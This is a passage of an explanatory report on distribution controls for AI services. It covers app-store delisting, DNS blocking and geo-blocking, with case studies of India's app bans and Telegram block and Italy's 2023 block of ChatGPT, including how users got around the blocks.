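# App stores and national app bans as ways to govern AI

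## How an AI service reaches its users and where it can be stopped

Distribution control is any measure that targets how an AI service reaches people rather than how a company builds or trains its model. An app store can refuse or remove an app, a state can order internet providers to block a website, and the maker of a phone's operating system can limit the software that users install from other sources. Governments used such measures on ordinary apps before they applied them to AI services. India banned a large group of Chinese apps in 2020. Italians lost access to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the national data protection authority. In January 2026, three countries blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

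App stores and national bans appeal to governments mostly for practical reasons. A government often has no authority over the company that trained a model, which may be based on another continent. It can much more easily reach the phones, networks and store accounts that its citizens use to access the model.

### The routes from a model to a person

Most people use AI as a hosted service. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the user's phone or laptop sends a question over the internet and displays the reply. The app holds little more than an interface and a login. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, or weights, as files that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Together, these two arrangements give six common routes to the user.

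| Route | Who can close it | What closing it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| App from the phone's own store | The store; the AI company | Copies already on phones; the website; on Android, installation from elsewhere |
| App installed from elsewhere (sideloading) | The operating-system maker; whoever hosts the file | The website; other hosts of the same file |
| Website | Internet providers; the AI company; its cloud host | Access through another country's network |
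| Programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model | The AI company; a cloud company that resells access | Resellers and apps under other names, until the AI company cuts them off |
| Feature inside another product, such as a search engine or a social network | The product's owner; the AI company | The model's own app and website |
| Downloaded weights | The site that hosts the files | Every copy already made, and every site that carries one |

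These routes overlap, so blocking one may leave another open. A chatbot works almost as well in a phone's browser as in an app, so a provider removed from an app store loses convenience and visibility but can still reach users. Many people use Grok inside the social network X, where a decision about the separate Grok app has no effect. A small developer's app may also send every question to a large company's model through the API without showing that company's name.

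Whether users can sideload apps, meaning install them from outside the official store, depends on the phone. *Competition in the Mobile Application Ecosystem* (2023), a study by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes Apple's App Store as the only approved source of additional apps for an iPhone. To install others, owners had to "jailbreak" the phone by removing Apple's restrictions, at some risk to its warranty and security. Google's Android system let owners install apps from other sources after some cumbersome security steps. Both companies have since changed their rules. Apple now allows apps from outside its store in some countries after a check it calls notarisation, and Google has introduced developer verification, which requires app makers to identify themselves.

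### How each kind of block works

App review is the set of checks a store makes before it accepts an app or an update, together with the rules it applies afterwards. The developer registers with the store, agrees to its terms, and uploads the program with a description, an age rating and a statement of the data it collects. Automated scans search the program for malicious code and forbidden functions, and human reviewers may try it out. The store then accepts the app or returns it with a reason. Each update goes through the same process, and the store can review the app again at any time, for instance after complaints. This process leaves a gap for hosted AI services, because the reviewer receives the app but the model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can change its behaviour the next day without submitting anything for review.

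Delisting removes an app from a store, either worldwide or in one country, since stores keep a separate catalogue for each country. In January 2025, Apple delisted TikTok and other apps from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, in the United States after a US law required it. According to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025), Apple ended both downloads and updates for users in the United States, while the apps stayed available abroad. Apple's support page, described in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly geoblocking downloads and updates of ByteDance-owned apps in the US* (2026), said that installed copies would work normally but that Americans who deleted one could not download it again. TikTok stopped working on American phones the weekend of the delisting only because TikTok switched off its own service. Delisting alone blocks new users immediately, while the installed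 base, the people who already have the app, shrinks slowly as phones break and old versions of the app become incompatible with the provider's servers.

A user's store account belongs to a country, so a person in the United States with a Chinese account used to be able to download apps from the Chinese catalogue. Apple appears to have stopped this for ByteDance's apps. According to 9to5Mac's summary of Wired's reporting, Wired spoke to dozens of users who had valid Chinese accounts but still saw a message that the app was unavailable in the country they were in. iThinkDifferent's *Apple blocks ByteDance Chinese apps for US iPhone users* dates the first reports to late January 2026 and lists Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot, among the affected apps. Apple declined to comment to Wired, so the legal reason is unconfirmed, though the timing matches the handover of TikTok's American business to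 a new joint venture.

A national block aims to keep everyone in a country away from a service, usually through DNS blocking. DNS, the Domain Name System, turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. When someone opens a site, their device sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server normally run by their internet provider. The resolver returns the address, and the device connects to it. *SAC127*, a 2025 report by the security committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, explains that a blocking resolver either denies that the name exists or returns false information, such as the address of a warning page. The site itself stays online. ICANN's summary of the report, *SSAC has published SAC127*, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and low cost. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) examines how companies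 and universities use the same technique on their own networks to keep people away from dangerous sites. A DNS block can also disable an installed app, which needs the same lookups, if the authorities have listed the right names.

Users can get around a block on their internet provider's DNS resolver by switching to a public one in their device's settings. Several large companies offer public resolvers, and ICANN's committee observed that people have been switching to them, partly out of concern for privacy. A government can respond by ordering providers to drop all traffic to the service's numerical address. This is harder to evade, but unrelated websites often share an address, and they are blocked too.

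In geo-blocking, the service itself refuses users from certain countries. Every request includes the sender's IP address, which the provider looks up in a database that assigns ranges of addresses to countries. If the database places the address in a country the provider does not serve, the server refuses the request. Zittrain (2003) recounts in *Internet Points of Control* how a French judge in 2000 wanted the web portal Yahoo to stop showing Nazi memorabilia to people in France without imposing French law on everybody else. A panel of experts concluded that Yahoo could sort visitors by location, and the court then asked it to do so. Many services now also check other evidence of location, such as a telephone number or a payment card.

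A VPN, or virtual private network, gets around much of this. The user's device opens an encrypted connection to a server in another country, and that server forwards the traffic. The local internet provider can tell that the customer is connected to the VPN but cannot read which names the customer looks up, so the DNS block has no effect. The AI service receives the VPN server's address, so the user appears to be in that server's country. A VPN is less useful when a service checks the user's telephone number or a store relies on the country of the account. Services can also refuse addresses they know belong to VPN companies.

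### Two companies and nearly every phone

Apple and Google control the operating systems on almost all smartphones outside China. The Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA (2025), the United Kingdom's competition regulator, estimates that between 90 and 100% of mobile devices in the country use one of their two platforms. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* reports that Android had 74% of worldwide smartphone sales from July to September 2026, Apple's iOS had 21%, and HarmonyOS, the system of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, had 5%. The iPhone had 54% of sales in the United States and 8% in India, and Android had the rest in both countries. In China, Android had 60%, HarmonyOS 22% and iOS 18%.

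Sales in one quarter are an imperfect guide to which phones people use. The analytics company StatCounter measures use by counting visits to websites. From January to September 2026, Android accounted for 68.5% of mobile web traffic and iOS for 31.3%, according to StatCounter figures that the app-building firm MobiLoud reproduces.

An operating system's market share can also differ from its app store's. Google's store does not operate in mainland China, where phone makers run their own. Elsewhere Google Play dominates, although Android permits other stores. Commenters told NTIA that it handled more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices. So for most of the world, Apple and Google decide whether a new user can install an app in the ordinary way. This makes their stores a chokepoint, meaning a point that many services must pass through and few companies control.

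A regulator that doesn't act through the app stores has to pursue developers one at a time. By NTIA's figures, Apple's store held about 2 million apps and Google's about 2.7 million. Kollnig and Shadbolt, in *How Decisions by Apple and Google obstruct App Privacy*, argue that the stores' central place and technical expertise put them in a unique position to apply the law across so many apps. They cite a 2018 study of app developers suggesting that store owners might be able to act faster than the authorities on privacy. Formal law may not be necessary. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission published non-binding recommendations on app privacy, and Apple and Google followed many of them.

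The same concentration worries competition authorities, but their remedies would loosen the stores' control over which apps reach users. On 22 October 2025 the CMA designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" for five years. The designation covers their operating systems, app distribution and browsers, and allows the CMA to impose new obligations. NTIA recommended looser limits on sideloading and on rival stores. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act places both stores among the very large platforms that must reduce "systemic risks", and Kollnig (2026), in *The App Economy*, focuses on this development. Governments are thus asking the stores to screen more while also asking them to allow ways around the screening. A later ban would also have to cover any rival stores that open.

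### Private gatekeepers for public rules

The theory behind this predates the web. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly benefit from it. He defined "gatekeeper liability" as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He had in mind professionals such as accountants and lawyers, whose corporate clients cannot easily manage without them.

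*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain 2006) quotes four conditions that Kraakman set for gatekeeper liability. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Private gatekeepers must lack enough incentive to stop it on their own. They must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever other options wrongdoers have in the market. Legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more expensive.

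For an AI service, these conditions reduce to whether the gatekeeper can detect the wrong, whether it has reason to act, and whether users can easily get around it. Detection depends heavily on what the authorities want stopped. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn away parties that fail a simple test, from "chaperones", who monitor a client through a long and close relationship. A store ordered to remove a named app needs only to be a bouncer, but one that must keep out chatbots that give dangerous advice to children has to be a chaperone, monitoring a model it does not host. A store has strong reason to act when it faces fines, as under the US law on TikTok, and weaker reason when it has only its own rules to enforce against apps that bring it revenue. Users of nearly every hosted service can get around the store by using the service's website.

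In a 2003 paper, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain divided the path of data across the internet into five stages and compared the prospects of control at each: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks in the middle, the recipient's internet provider, and the recipient. The source bears the clearest responsibility but may be abroad and able to ignore a court judgment, and its internet provider is often abroad too. Filtering software on the recipient's computer works only if the owner agrees to install it. Zittrain considered the recipient's provider the most promising point of control because it is local, has property the state can seize, and is one of a small number of companies. In 2000, the ten largest American providers had over 66% of the market by revenue.

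Pennsylvania had just tried this with a law of February 2002, which gave internet providers five business days to disable access to child pornography after the state's attorney general notified them. WorldCom refused to act on informal notices but later complied with a court order. It said its network could not separate Pennsylvanians from other customers, so it applied the blocks to all its subscribers. Zittrain expected engineers to solve that problem, and modern geo-blocking suggests he was largely right.

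In his second paper, Zittrain predicted that regulators would turn to software authors and to the question of which programs a computer can run, because networks without a central operator and tools that conceal a user's identity were removing the older points of control. He also noticed that consumers were moving from open PCs to more closed devices for their own reasons. The iPhone went on sale the following year, and its store is in effect a filter on the recipient's own machine. Zittrain had written in 2003 that getting people to install filters on computers they own was not easy, but iPhone buyers accept this one as part of the product.

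Natasha Tusikov's *Chokepoints* examines how governments get gatekeepers to cooperate, through eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 in which companies such as Google and PayPal undertook to act against websites selling counterfeit goods. The agreements covered advertising, domain names, marketplaces, payments and search. They were officially voluntary, but Tusikov calls that label "a deliberate misnomer" because officials from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Commission had applied varying degrees of coercion. The companies also had their own financial and reputational reasons to cooperate. Tusikov is concerned about accountability, since large firms ended up judging which technologies and services were lawful. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* raises a similar worry about regulators who enlist big companies to inspect and punish others. The method helps agencies that are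 short of resources, but a poor design creates unaccountable power. This concern applies to app stores because when a store removes an app after a private request from an official, there may be no order for a court to review.

Four questions bring out how much a distribution control achieved in any particular case.

1. Which channel did it close? A removal from one store and a block by every internet provider in the country may both appear in the news as a "ban".
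2. Who could still use the service? New users, existing users and determined users (those willing to set up a VPN, a foreign store account or a sideloaded app) often fare quite differently under the same measure.
3. How long did it last? Some blocks end within weeks because the parties reach a settlement, and others remain in force for years.
4. Did the provider change its conduct? It may fix the fault that prompted the measure, make a smaller concession, leave the country, or simply wait.

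## India's app bans, 2020 to 2026

On 29 June 2020, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) blocked 59 Chinese apps, including the video app TikTok, the messaging service WeChat, the clothing retailer Shein and a translation tool from the search company Baidu. In the official announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps* (2020), the ministry cited complaints that some apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad. It called this a threat to national security and privacy, but presented no evidence against any particular app. Indian and Chinese soldiers had clashed at the border two weeks earlier. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, notes that observers thought the clash explained the ban better than the stated legal grounds did.

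MeitY blocked another 118 apps on 2 September and 43 on 24 November, according to SCL's legal commentary *India's Block on Chinese Applications* (2021). That brought the total to 220. *Out in the Open*, a technical study of the bans by Gosain, Singh and colleagues, reports that the government made all 220 blocks permanent at the end of January 2021.

The next large round, in 2025, was much less visible. In three orders between 29 April and 15 May, MeitY told Google to remove more than 3,000 apps from its Play Store. The orders followed a terrorist attack at Pahalgam, in Kashmir, and many of the apps' developers were in Pakistan. *MeitY directs Google to remove over 3,000 apps, citing India-Pakistan tensions* (Panchutantra, 2025) lists VPN services, Islamic religious apps, streaming platforms and AI tools among the apps. The Free Press Journal calls the AI tools "AI generators" and also lists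 calculators and wallpaper apps. The orders became public through Lumen, a database of requests to remove online content. Officials then withdrew the disclosures, and neither MeitY nor Google explained why.

A blocking order doesn't always lead to an app's removal. Earlier in 2025 MeitY ordered 119 apps on Google Play blocked, but only 15 had disappeared when Storyboard18 published *India's app block order on Google Play Store*. In June 2026 the ministry used the same legal power to block the messaging service Telegram for a week to protect a national examination. Telegram says it has more than 150 million users in India.

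### Section 69A and the secrecy rule

All these orders rest on Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, 2000. It lets the central government block public access to any information held on or sent through a computer if officials consider this "necessary or expedient" on grounds that include India's sovereignty and defence, the security of the state, relations with friendly countries and public order. Consumer protection and product safety are not among them, so the government has to present a complaint about an app as a matter of security or public order.

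The orders bind intermediaries, which are companies that carry or host other people's information, such as internet providers. Staff of an intermediary that disobeys face up to seven years in prison. Users face no penalty under the section. In answers to freedom-of-information requests cited by SCL, MeitY said that it "blocks" apps and does not "ban" them, and that the law prescribes no punishment for individuals who use a blocked app. MeitY also said that its order on the game PUBG applied to the app and not to the company behind it. SCL's lawyers still thought that getting around a block might break other Indian laws.

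A set of 2009 rules, usually called the Blocking Rules, sets out the procedure. Ordinarily, an official forwards a complaint to a designated officer of at least joint secretary rank, a senior grade in the civil service. A committee of government officials examines it, and the affected party can present its case before the decision. The reasons must be in writing. In an emergency, Rule 9 lets the government issue the order first and have the committee consider it afterwards. MeitY used this emergency route against Telegram, and the committee met the day after the order.

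Rule 16 requires strict confidentiality about complaints and the action taken on them. The 2020 orders were still unpublished when SCL wrote about them a year later. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, the state often refuses to show an order even to the owner of the blocked material, which makes it very difficult for the owner to appeal. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), in which India's Supreme Court upheld Section 69A as a narrow power with several safeguards, including written reasons that would let people challenge an order in court.

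### Who enforced the 2020 bans

Indians who opened TikTok after the ban saw a notice about the government's order instead of videos. Gosain and colleagues found that the notice came from TikTok's own server, not from the internet providers that enforce India's website blocks.

The team, most of them based in India, took the names of the 220 apps from government press releases and searched for them in the Apple and Google stores. The Indian stores no longer carried them. Sixty were also gone from stores abroad and had probably closed down. Contacts in other countries obtained the remaining 160, and the researchers installed these on their own phones in India and tested each one by hand. They repeated the tests on four internet providers that together serve more than 95% of Indian customers, and recorded the traffic between phone and server.

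When a provider blocks a service, such recordings normally show a false result from the address lookup, a failed connection, or an encrypted session that breaks off as it begins. The researchers saw none of these with any of the apps. For TikTok, the lookup returned a correct address, the connection opened, and the server presented TikTok's genuine security certificate before refusing to supply any videos.

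To find out how the servers identified Indian users, the researchers varied the internet address a request appeared to come from and the location of the server that answered it. For 16 of the 24 apps that did not work, the servers were blocking requests from Indian addresses. The other eight, including TikTok, stayed blocked whichever address and server location the researchers tried. The researchers took apart TikTok's code and found that the app read the country of the phone's SIM card and sent it to the server. A colleague in Germany with an Indian SIM card was also blocked.

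At first those eight apps relied on the SIM card alone. After the ban became permanent, seven of them also began to check the internet address.

| Number of apps | Result in India |
|---|---|
| 60 | Apparently defunct everywhere |
| 136 | Missing from the stores, but worked once installed |
| 16 | Refused Indian internet addresses |
| 7 | Refused Indian internet addresses and Indian SIM cards |
| 1 (MICO Chat) | Refused Indian SIM cards only |

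The ban probably affected a much larger share of users than of apps. Of the 160 surviving apps, 85% worked for anybody who had a copy, but the 24 that blocked Indian users included TikTok, PUBG, Shein, the file-sharing tool ShareIt and UC Browser. The block also applied to people who had already installed those apps, whom a simple removal from app stores would not have affected. The researchers eventually got all 160 apps to work, but they did not test whether people without technical training could do the same.

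It is uncertain why the publishers did this. Gosain's *App Servers not ISPs are Blocking App Usage in India* reports anecdotal evidence that they expected the ban to be temporary and that some were asking the government for permission to relaunch. That would explain their conduct in 2020, but not why seven of them tightened their checks after the ban became permanent. Those seven may still have had other business in India to protect.

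### Where TikTok's users went

TikTok had around 200 million users in India when it was banned, and the country was ByteDance's largest market outside China. Nachiappan's *India's Tryst with TikTok*, a March 2023 policy brief, names Instagram and YouTube as the biggest winners. Both offered short videos, through Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts, and both saw a jump in Indian users and invested heavily in Indian creators. Indian companies had hoped to replace TikTok, and Moj, Josh and Roposo raised money from investors, but nearly three years after the ban Nachiappan did not consider any of them a success.

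The ban was hardest on creators in villages and small towns, many of whom never found a comparable audience elsewhere. There was little public protest, even from people who had earned their living on TikTok.

Nachiappan's brief gives no figures for how many people moved to each service, so it is unclear how much of Instagram's and YouTube's growth came from former TikTok users. It is still believable that TikTok users moved to them, since both had large audiences in India before the ban and could add short videos to apps that people already used. The ban had mixed results for the government's stated purpose. TikTok stopped serving most Indians, so a Chinese company presumably collected far less data about them. But they then gave similar data to American companies, and Nachiappan argues that a privacy law covering every social media company would have done more good.

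There is less evidence about copycat apps. In 2020, a software developer warned that bans push people towards unofficial and possibly compromised copies. The warning came in *The government ban of 59 apps citing security concerns*, a discussion on the forum of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The developer pointed to Indian replacements whose makers boasted of building them in three or four days, too little time to make them secure. The worry was reasonable, but nobody in the discussion had counted the copies or the people harmed by them.

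### The Telegram block of June 2026

India's National Testing Agency was due to repeat the entrance exam for medical colleges on 21 June 2026, with about 2.2 million candidates. On 21 May it told MeitY that people were using Telegram to circulate supposed exam papers and false claims of leaks. Telegram's message-editing feature was a particular concern because a fraudster could post a harmless file before the exam, replace it with the real questions afterwards, and point to the original posting time as proof of a leak.

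Gupta (2026) describes what followed in *India's Telegram Ban Was Temporary. The Power Behind It Is Not*. MeitY met Telegram on 3 June and sent it a list of about 1,300 links on 9 June. Telegram disabled 900 of them. On the afternoon of 16 June, the ministry ordered the whole service blocked within one hour, until 22 June. Telegram also had to switch off message editing until 30 June. The order prohibited publishing any part of it, although the testing agency had announced the restrictions that morning.

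The order against Telegram covered more channels than the TikTok order had closed in practice, because it told the Department of Telecommunications to instruct both app stores and internet providers. Google delisted Telegram the same day, and Apple had done so by the next (Deccan Chronicle, *Telegram Stops Working for Existing Users in India but Operational on VPN*, 2026). This time the internet providers also took part. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) uses measurements from OONI, whose volunteers run software that tests whether sites and apps are reachable. Three providers, including Reliance Jio, returned false addresses for Telegram's website. On other networks, connections to the correct address failed, and on at least two the encrypted session broke off at the start.

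One provider's block seems to have spread beyond India. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach. The internet analysis company Kentik concluded that the Indian operator Rcom had falsely announced Telegram's addresses as its own, which misdirected Telegram's traffic. The announcement reached networks abroad and caused outages in several countries, but many international carriers rejected it automatically, which limited the damage.

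Telegram went to court the day after the order. On 19 June, Justice Tejas Karia of the Delhi High Court ruled for the government in *Telegram FZ LLC v. Union of India* (2026). Telegram had argued that Section 69A lets the government block particular information, such as a channel or a file, but not an entire service. According to SCC Online's *Section 69-A, IT Act empowers platform-wide blocking* (2026), the judge rejected this argument because the Act defines "information" to include computer programmes, software and databases. An app consists of these, so it is also information that the government can block.

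The judge then considered whether the block was proportionate, using a four-part test from a 2020 Supreme Court case about internet shutdowns in Kashmir. The government needed a legitimate aim, a measure rationally connected to that aim, a real need for the measure, and no less restrictive way to achieve the aim. Protecting the examination met the first requirement. On the others, the judge accepted that removing individual channels had failed, because the operators kept mirror and reserve channels and moved their followers to them after each removal. He also gave much weight to the block's end date, the day after the examination.

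The Internet Freedom Foundation had objected as soon as the agency announced the restrictions. ThePrint's *Disproportionate, band-aid solution* (2026) quotes its statement that the shutdown was "a disproportionate answer to exam fraud". Like Telegram, the foundation read Section 69A as a power to block specific information. It also questioned the order to disable editing, which required the company to redesign its product nationwide and, in the foundation's view, cited no clear legal authority. Apar Gupta, who founded the group, argues that the judge barely examined whether a narrower measure would have worked. He points out that the head of the testing agency had admitted there was no leak, only fake messages that spread panic. That somewhat weakens the case for urgency, but the government had also complained about the fakes, which could alarm candidates even if no real paper had leaked.

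Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, is less hostile to the ruling and considers the judge's reading defensible on the text of the Act. The ruling was the first reasoned decision that Section 69A covers a whole platform, since no court had tested the 2020 blocks in this way. Singh finds a different gap, which is that the definition sets no limit on what the government may block, because browsers, operating systems and websites also consist of software. He would let the government block a whole platform only as a last resort, for a fixed period and with a recorded finding that narrower measures could not work.

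The block ended on schedule. On 23 June Telegram returned to Google Play and existing users could connect again, but Apple's store still did not offer the app at noon, according to The Hitavada's *Telegram returns in India as temporary ban expires* (2026). During the dispute Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said the company had removed hundreds of offending channels and was making the label on edited messages more visible. Officials said they had pressed Telegram for corrections at least 35 times since October 2024, so the block alone probably does not explain these changes.

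### Reading the VPN figures

Reports of the block gave several figures for VPN use that seem inconsistent. Most came from Appfigures and Sensor Tower, two companies that estimate app downloads. Digital Terminal's *India Sees 919,000 VPN Downloads in a Day* (2026) gave the largest figure, while TechCrunch's *Telegram ban in India sparks a rush to VPNs, rival apps* (2026) gave a smaller count from Appfigures and a rise of only 10% from Sensor Tower.

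| Company | Apps counted | Day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures | "Major" VPN apps | 16 June | 208,000 downloads, 49% above the recent daily average |
| Appfigures | 100 most popular VPN apps | 17 June | 919,000 downloads, 76% above the average for 9 to 15 June |
| Sensor Tower | The whole VPN category | 17 June | 10% more downloads than on 16 June |

Appfigures' 76% compares the 919,000 downloads on 17 June with an ordinary week. Sensor Tower compared 17 June with the day before, when the block had already begun and many people had presumably already looked for a VPN, which helps explain why it found a smaller rise. This difference accounts for only part of the gap. Appfigures counted 645,000 downloads on 16 June for the same 100 apps, according to telecomlive's *Triggered by Telegram curbs, VPN downloads hit 2026 high* (2026), so its own one-day rise was 42%. The rest of the gap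 must come from differences in the apps counted and in how each company makes its estimates.

These figures also count downloads rather than people. The top 100 VPN apps had about 520,000 downloads on an ordinary day in the week before the block, and roughly 400,000 more than that on 17 June. The increase amounts to fewer than three downloads for every thousand of Telegram's 150 million Indian users. Some people download several VPNs before they find one that works, and others aren't counted because they already had one. The figures are good evidence of a sudden demand for ways around the block, but they can't establish what share of users got through.

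Similar caution applies to Sensor Tower's estimate that Telegram's daily users in India rose by 17% on the day of the announcement. The testing agency announced the restrictions in the morning and MeitY issued its order in the afternoon, so Telegram worked normally for much of that day. Many people may have opened it to check whether it still worked, or to tell their contacts where to find them. The internet company Cloudflare recorded a sharp increase in address lookups for Telegram over two days, but warned TechCrunch that phones failing to connect could have caused it.

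Some users turned to other apps. Downloads of Signal, a rival messaging service, rose by 322% on Google Play and 72% on Apple's store. Google Play downloads of iMe, a little-known app linked to Telegram, rose from about 827 a day to 50,900 on 16 June. These installs, made within hours of the announcement, give some support to the worry from 2020 about substitutes, although nothing suggests that iMe was unsafe.

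### From social apps to chatbots

The Free Press Journal's history of these orders, which runs to June 2026, includes no block of a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. The closest cases are the AI generators in the 2025 orders. Because of Rule 16, the lack of a published order is weak evidence that a small service hasn't been blocked, but users of a major chatbot would notice a block at once, as Telegram's users did.

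The government could easily find a legal basis for banning a chatbot. A chatbot's app and website are software, so they count as "information" under the Delhi High Court's reading. The 2020 complaint that apps send Indians' data to servers abroad applies at least as well to a foreign chatbot with which people discuss their health or work. A foreign provider might also have trouble defending itself on free-speech grounds. Singh describes a 2025 Karnataka High Court decision, in a case brought by the social network X, that only citizens can rely on the constitutional right to free expression. X's appeal was still pending in June 2026.

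The effect on users would be different, because a social network is useful to each person only if others use it. Suppose nine in ten of TikTok's Indian users leave after a ban. Anyone who evades it will see fewer new videos from people nearby, and a creator who returns will have lost most of the local audience. Each departure gives the others less reason to stay, so a permanent ban can destroy the network within a country even if it is fairly easy to evade. Telegram's users had reason to keep trying to get around the block in 2026 because it was due to end within a week and their contacts were likely to return.

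A person can get nearly all the value of a chatbot even if no one else uses it. If nine in ten Indian users of a banned chatbot gave up, the tenth would get the same answers as before and have as much reason to keep using it. A ban would therefore have to stop people one by one, because some users leaving would not push others to leave. Determined users would probably stay as long as they could still reach the chatbot.

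Most people, however, would have less reason to look for that route. They would lose only saved conversations and some familiarity by switching chatbots, whereas leaving a social network means persuading friends or followers to come along. If good rivals remain available, a ban on one chatbot could move most of its users quickly and with little protest. That would suit a government worried about one company's handling of data. It would do much less about something that all chatbots do, such as giving bad medical advice, because users would get the advice from a different company.

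The provider's cooperation would matter as much as it did in 2020. A chatbot's provider could geo-block India and reject Indian phone numbers, much as TikTok refused Indian SIM cards. A provider with paying customers in India has a strong reason to comply, but one with no business there may do nothing, like the publishers of the 136 apps that kept working, and leave the government to rely on internet providers. An order also may not cover other firms' apps that use the same model through its API, since MeitY's answer about PUBG suggests that an order applies only to the app it names.

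## Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 and the countries OpenAI does not serve

On 30 March 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The order temporarily limited OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy and took effect as soon as the company received it. ChatGPT cannot answer users without processing their data, so in practice OpenAI could obey only by closing the service to people there.

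OpenAI complied almost at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law across Europe, records that OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate. The block ran on the company's own servers, as TikTok's did in India.

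The Garante acted after a data breach that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* dates the report of the breach to 20 March. Most of the authority's complaints, however, concerned ChatGPT's normal operation. It saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the final decision in the case, the authority also objected that some of ChatGPT's statements were false and that the service did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13.

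App stores played no part in Italy's block, because OpenAI did not release its first phone app, for the iPhone, until May 2023, after the block had ended. People reached ChatGPT through its website or the API, so the Italian case shows what happens when a government gets a chatbot's website closed and little else. OpenAI's technology remained available in Italy through GitHub Copilot, a paid programming assistant that GitHub developed with OpenAI.

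### The price of reopening

OpenAI's executives and the Garante's commissioners spoke by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and said it would suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April (seven conditions) | Explain on its website how it uses personal data for training, and show Italian users this notice; let users and non-users object to that use; let people have false statements about them corrected or erased; stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data; ask Italian users their age |
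| 15 May | Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for real age verification, to start by 30 September |

None of these conditions required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the model. The Garante said in its press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), that the urgency would pass once OpenAI complied, but the investigation would continue.

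ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had added information to its website about the data it uses for training. The company also promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to give users throughout the European Union, not only in Italy, a new form for objecting to the use of their data in training, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). The age check was a weaker measure, since the Garante had asked only for a gate that relied on the age a user typed in, which a child could easily get past by lying.

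The Garante had much less leverage once the service was running again. It fined OpenAI in 2024, and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists among the grounds a failure to run the information campaign as the 2023 order had prescribed. OpenAI had met the conditions for reopening, but in the Garante's view it fell short on a further condition due two weeks later.

### What happened to Italian programmers

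The sudden block let economists compare Italy with nearby countries where ChatGPT stayed available. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used time-stamped records of public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their sample had 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France.

They measured how activity in Italy changed between the last Monday and Tuesday in March and the first Monday and Tuesday of the block, then subtracted the change in Austria and France over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. It assumes that without the block, activity in Italy would have changed as it did in the other two countries.

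The study's preferred measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program that other people can install. On a typical day, about 2.4% of users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile did so. In Italy that figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the comparison countries. There was no significant difference on the next three working days studied (5, 6 and 11 April).

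The sample included only about 960 Italians with an affiliation, so the fall of half corresponds to roughly two dozen missing releases over two days. Three broader measures of the same people's activity did not change significantly, and users without an affiliation showed no significant change on any measure. These results do not support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that the "output" of Italian developers fell by around 50%.

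### Signs of evasion

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that releases recovered because people found ways around the block. To check, they collected daily figures on Google searches about VPNs and on the use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. They used other EU countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the block.

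Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52.2 percentage points higher than this estimate. It averaged 20.6 points higher over the working week. These are points on an index of searches relative to the busiest time in the same country and period. Google doesn't publish the number of searches, so the figures don't measure how many Italians looked for a VPN.

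The increase faded over the following three days. People may have stopped searching because they had found a VPN or because they had given up. As with the VPN downloads after India's Telegram order, the figures can't show how many people succeeded.

The Tor results are harder to interpret. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's publicly listed relays barely changed, but the number using "bridges", entry points that Tor does not list publicly, was about 9.4% higher than expected over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges because ChatGPT was less likely to detect and refuse them. This is doubtful. A bridge hides Tor from the user's internet provider, but the website still sees the address of the last relay in the chain, which is public whether or not the user connects through a bridge. Some Italians may simply have followed general advice on evading censorship,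 or the rise may have had little to do with ChatGPT.

### Two later studies of the same block

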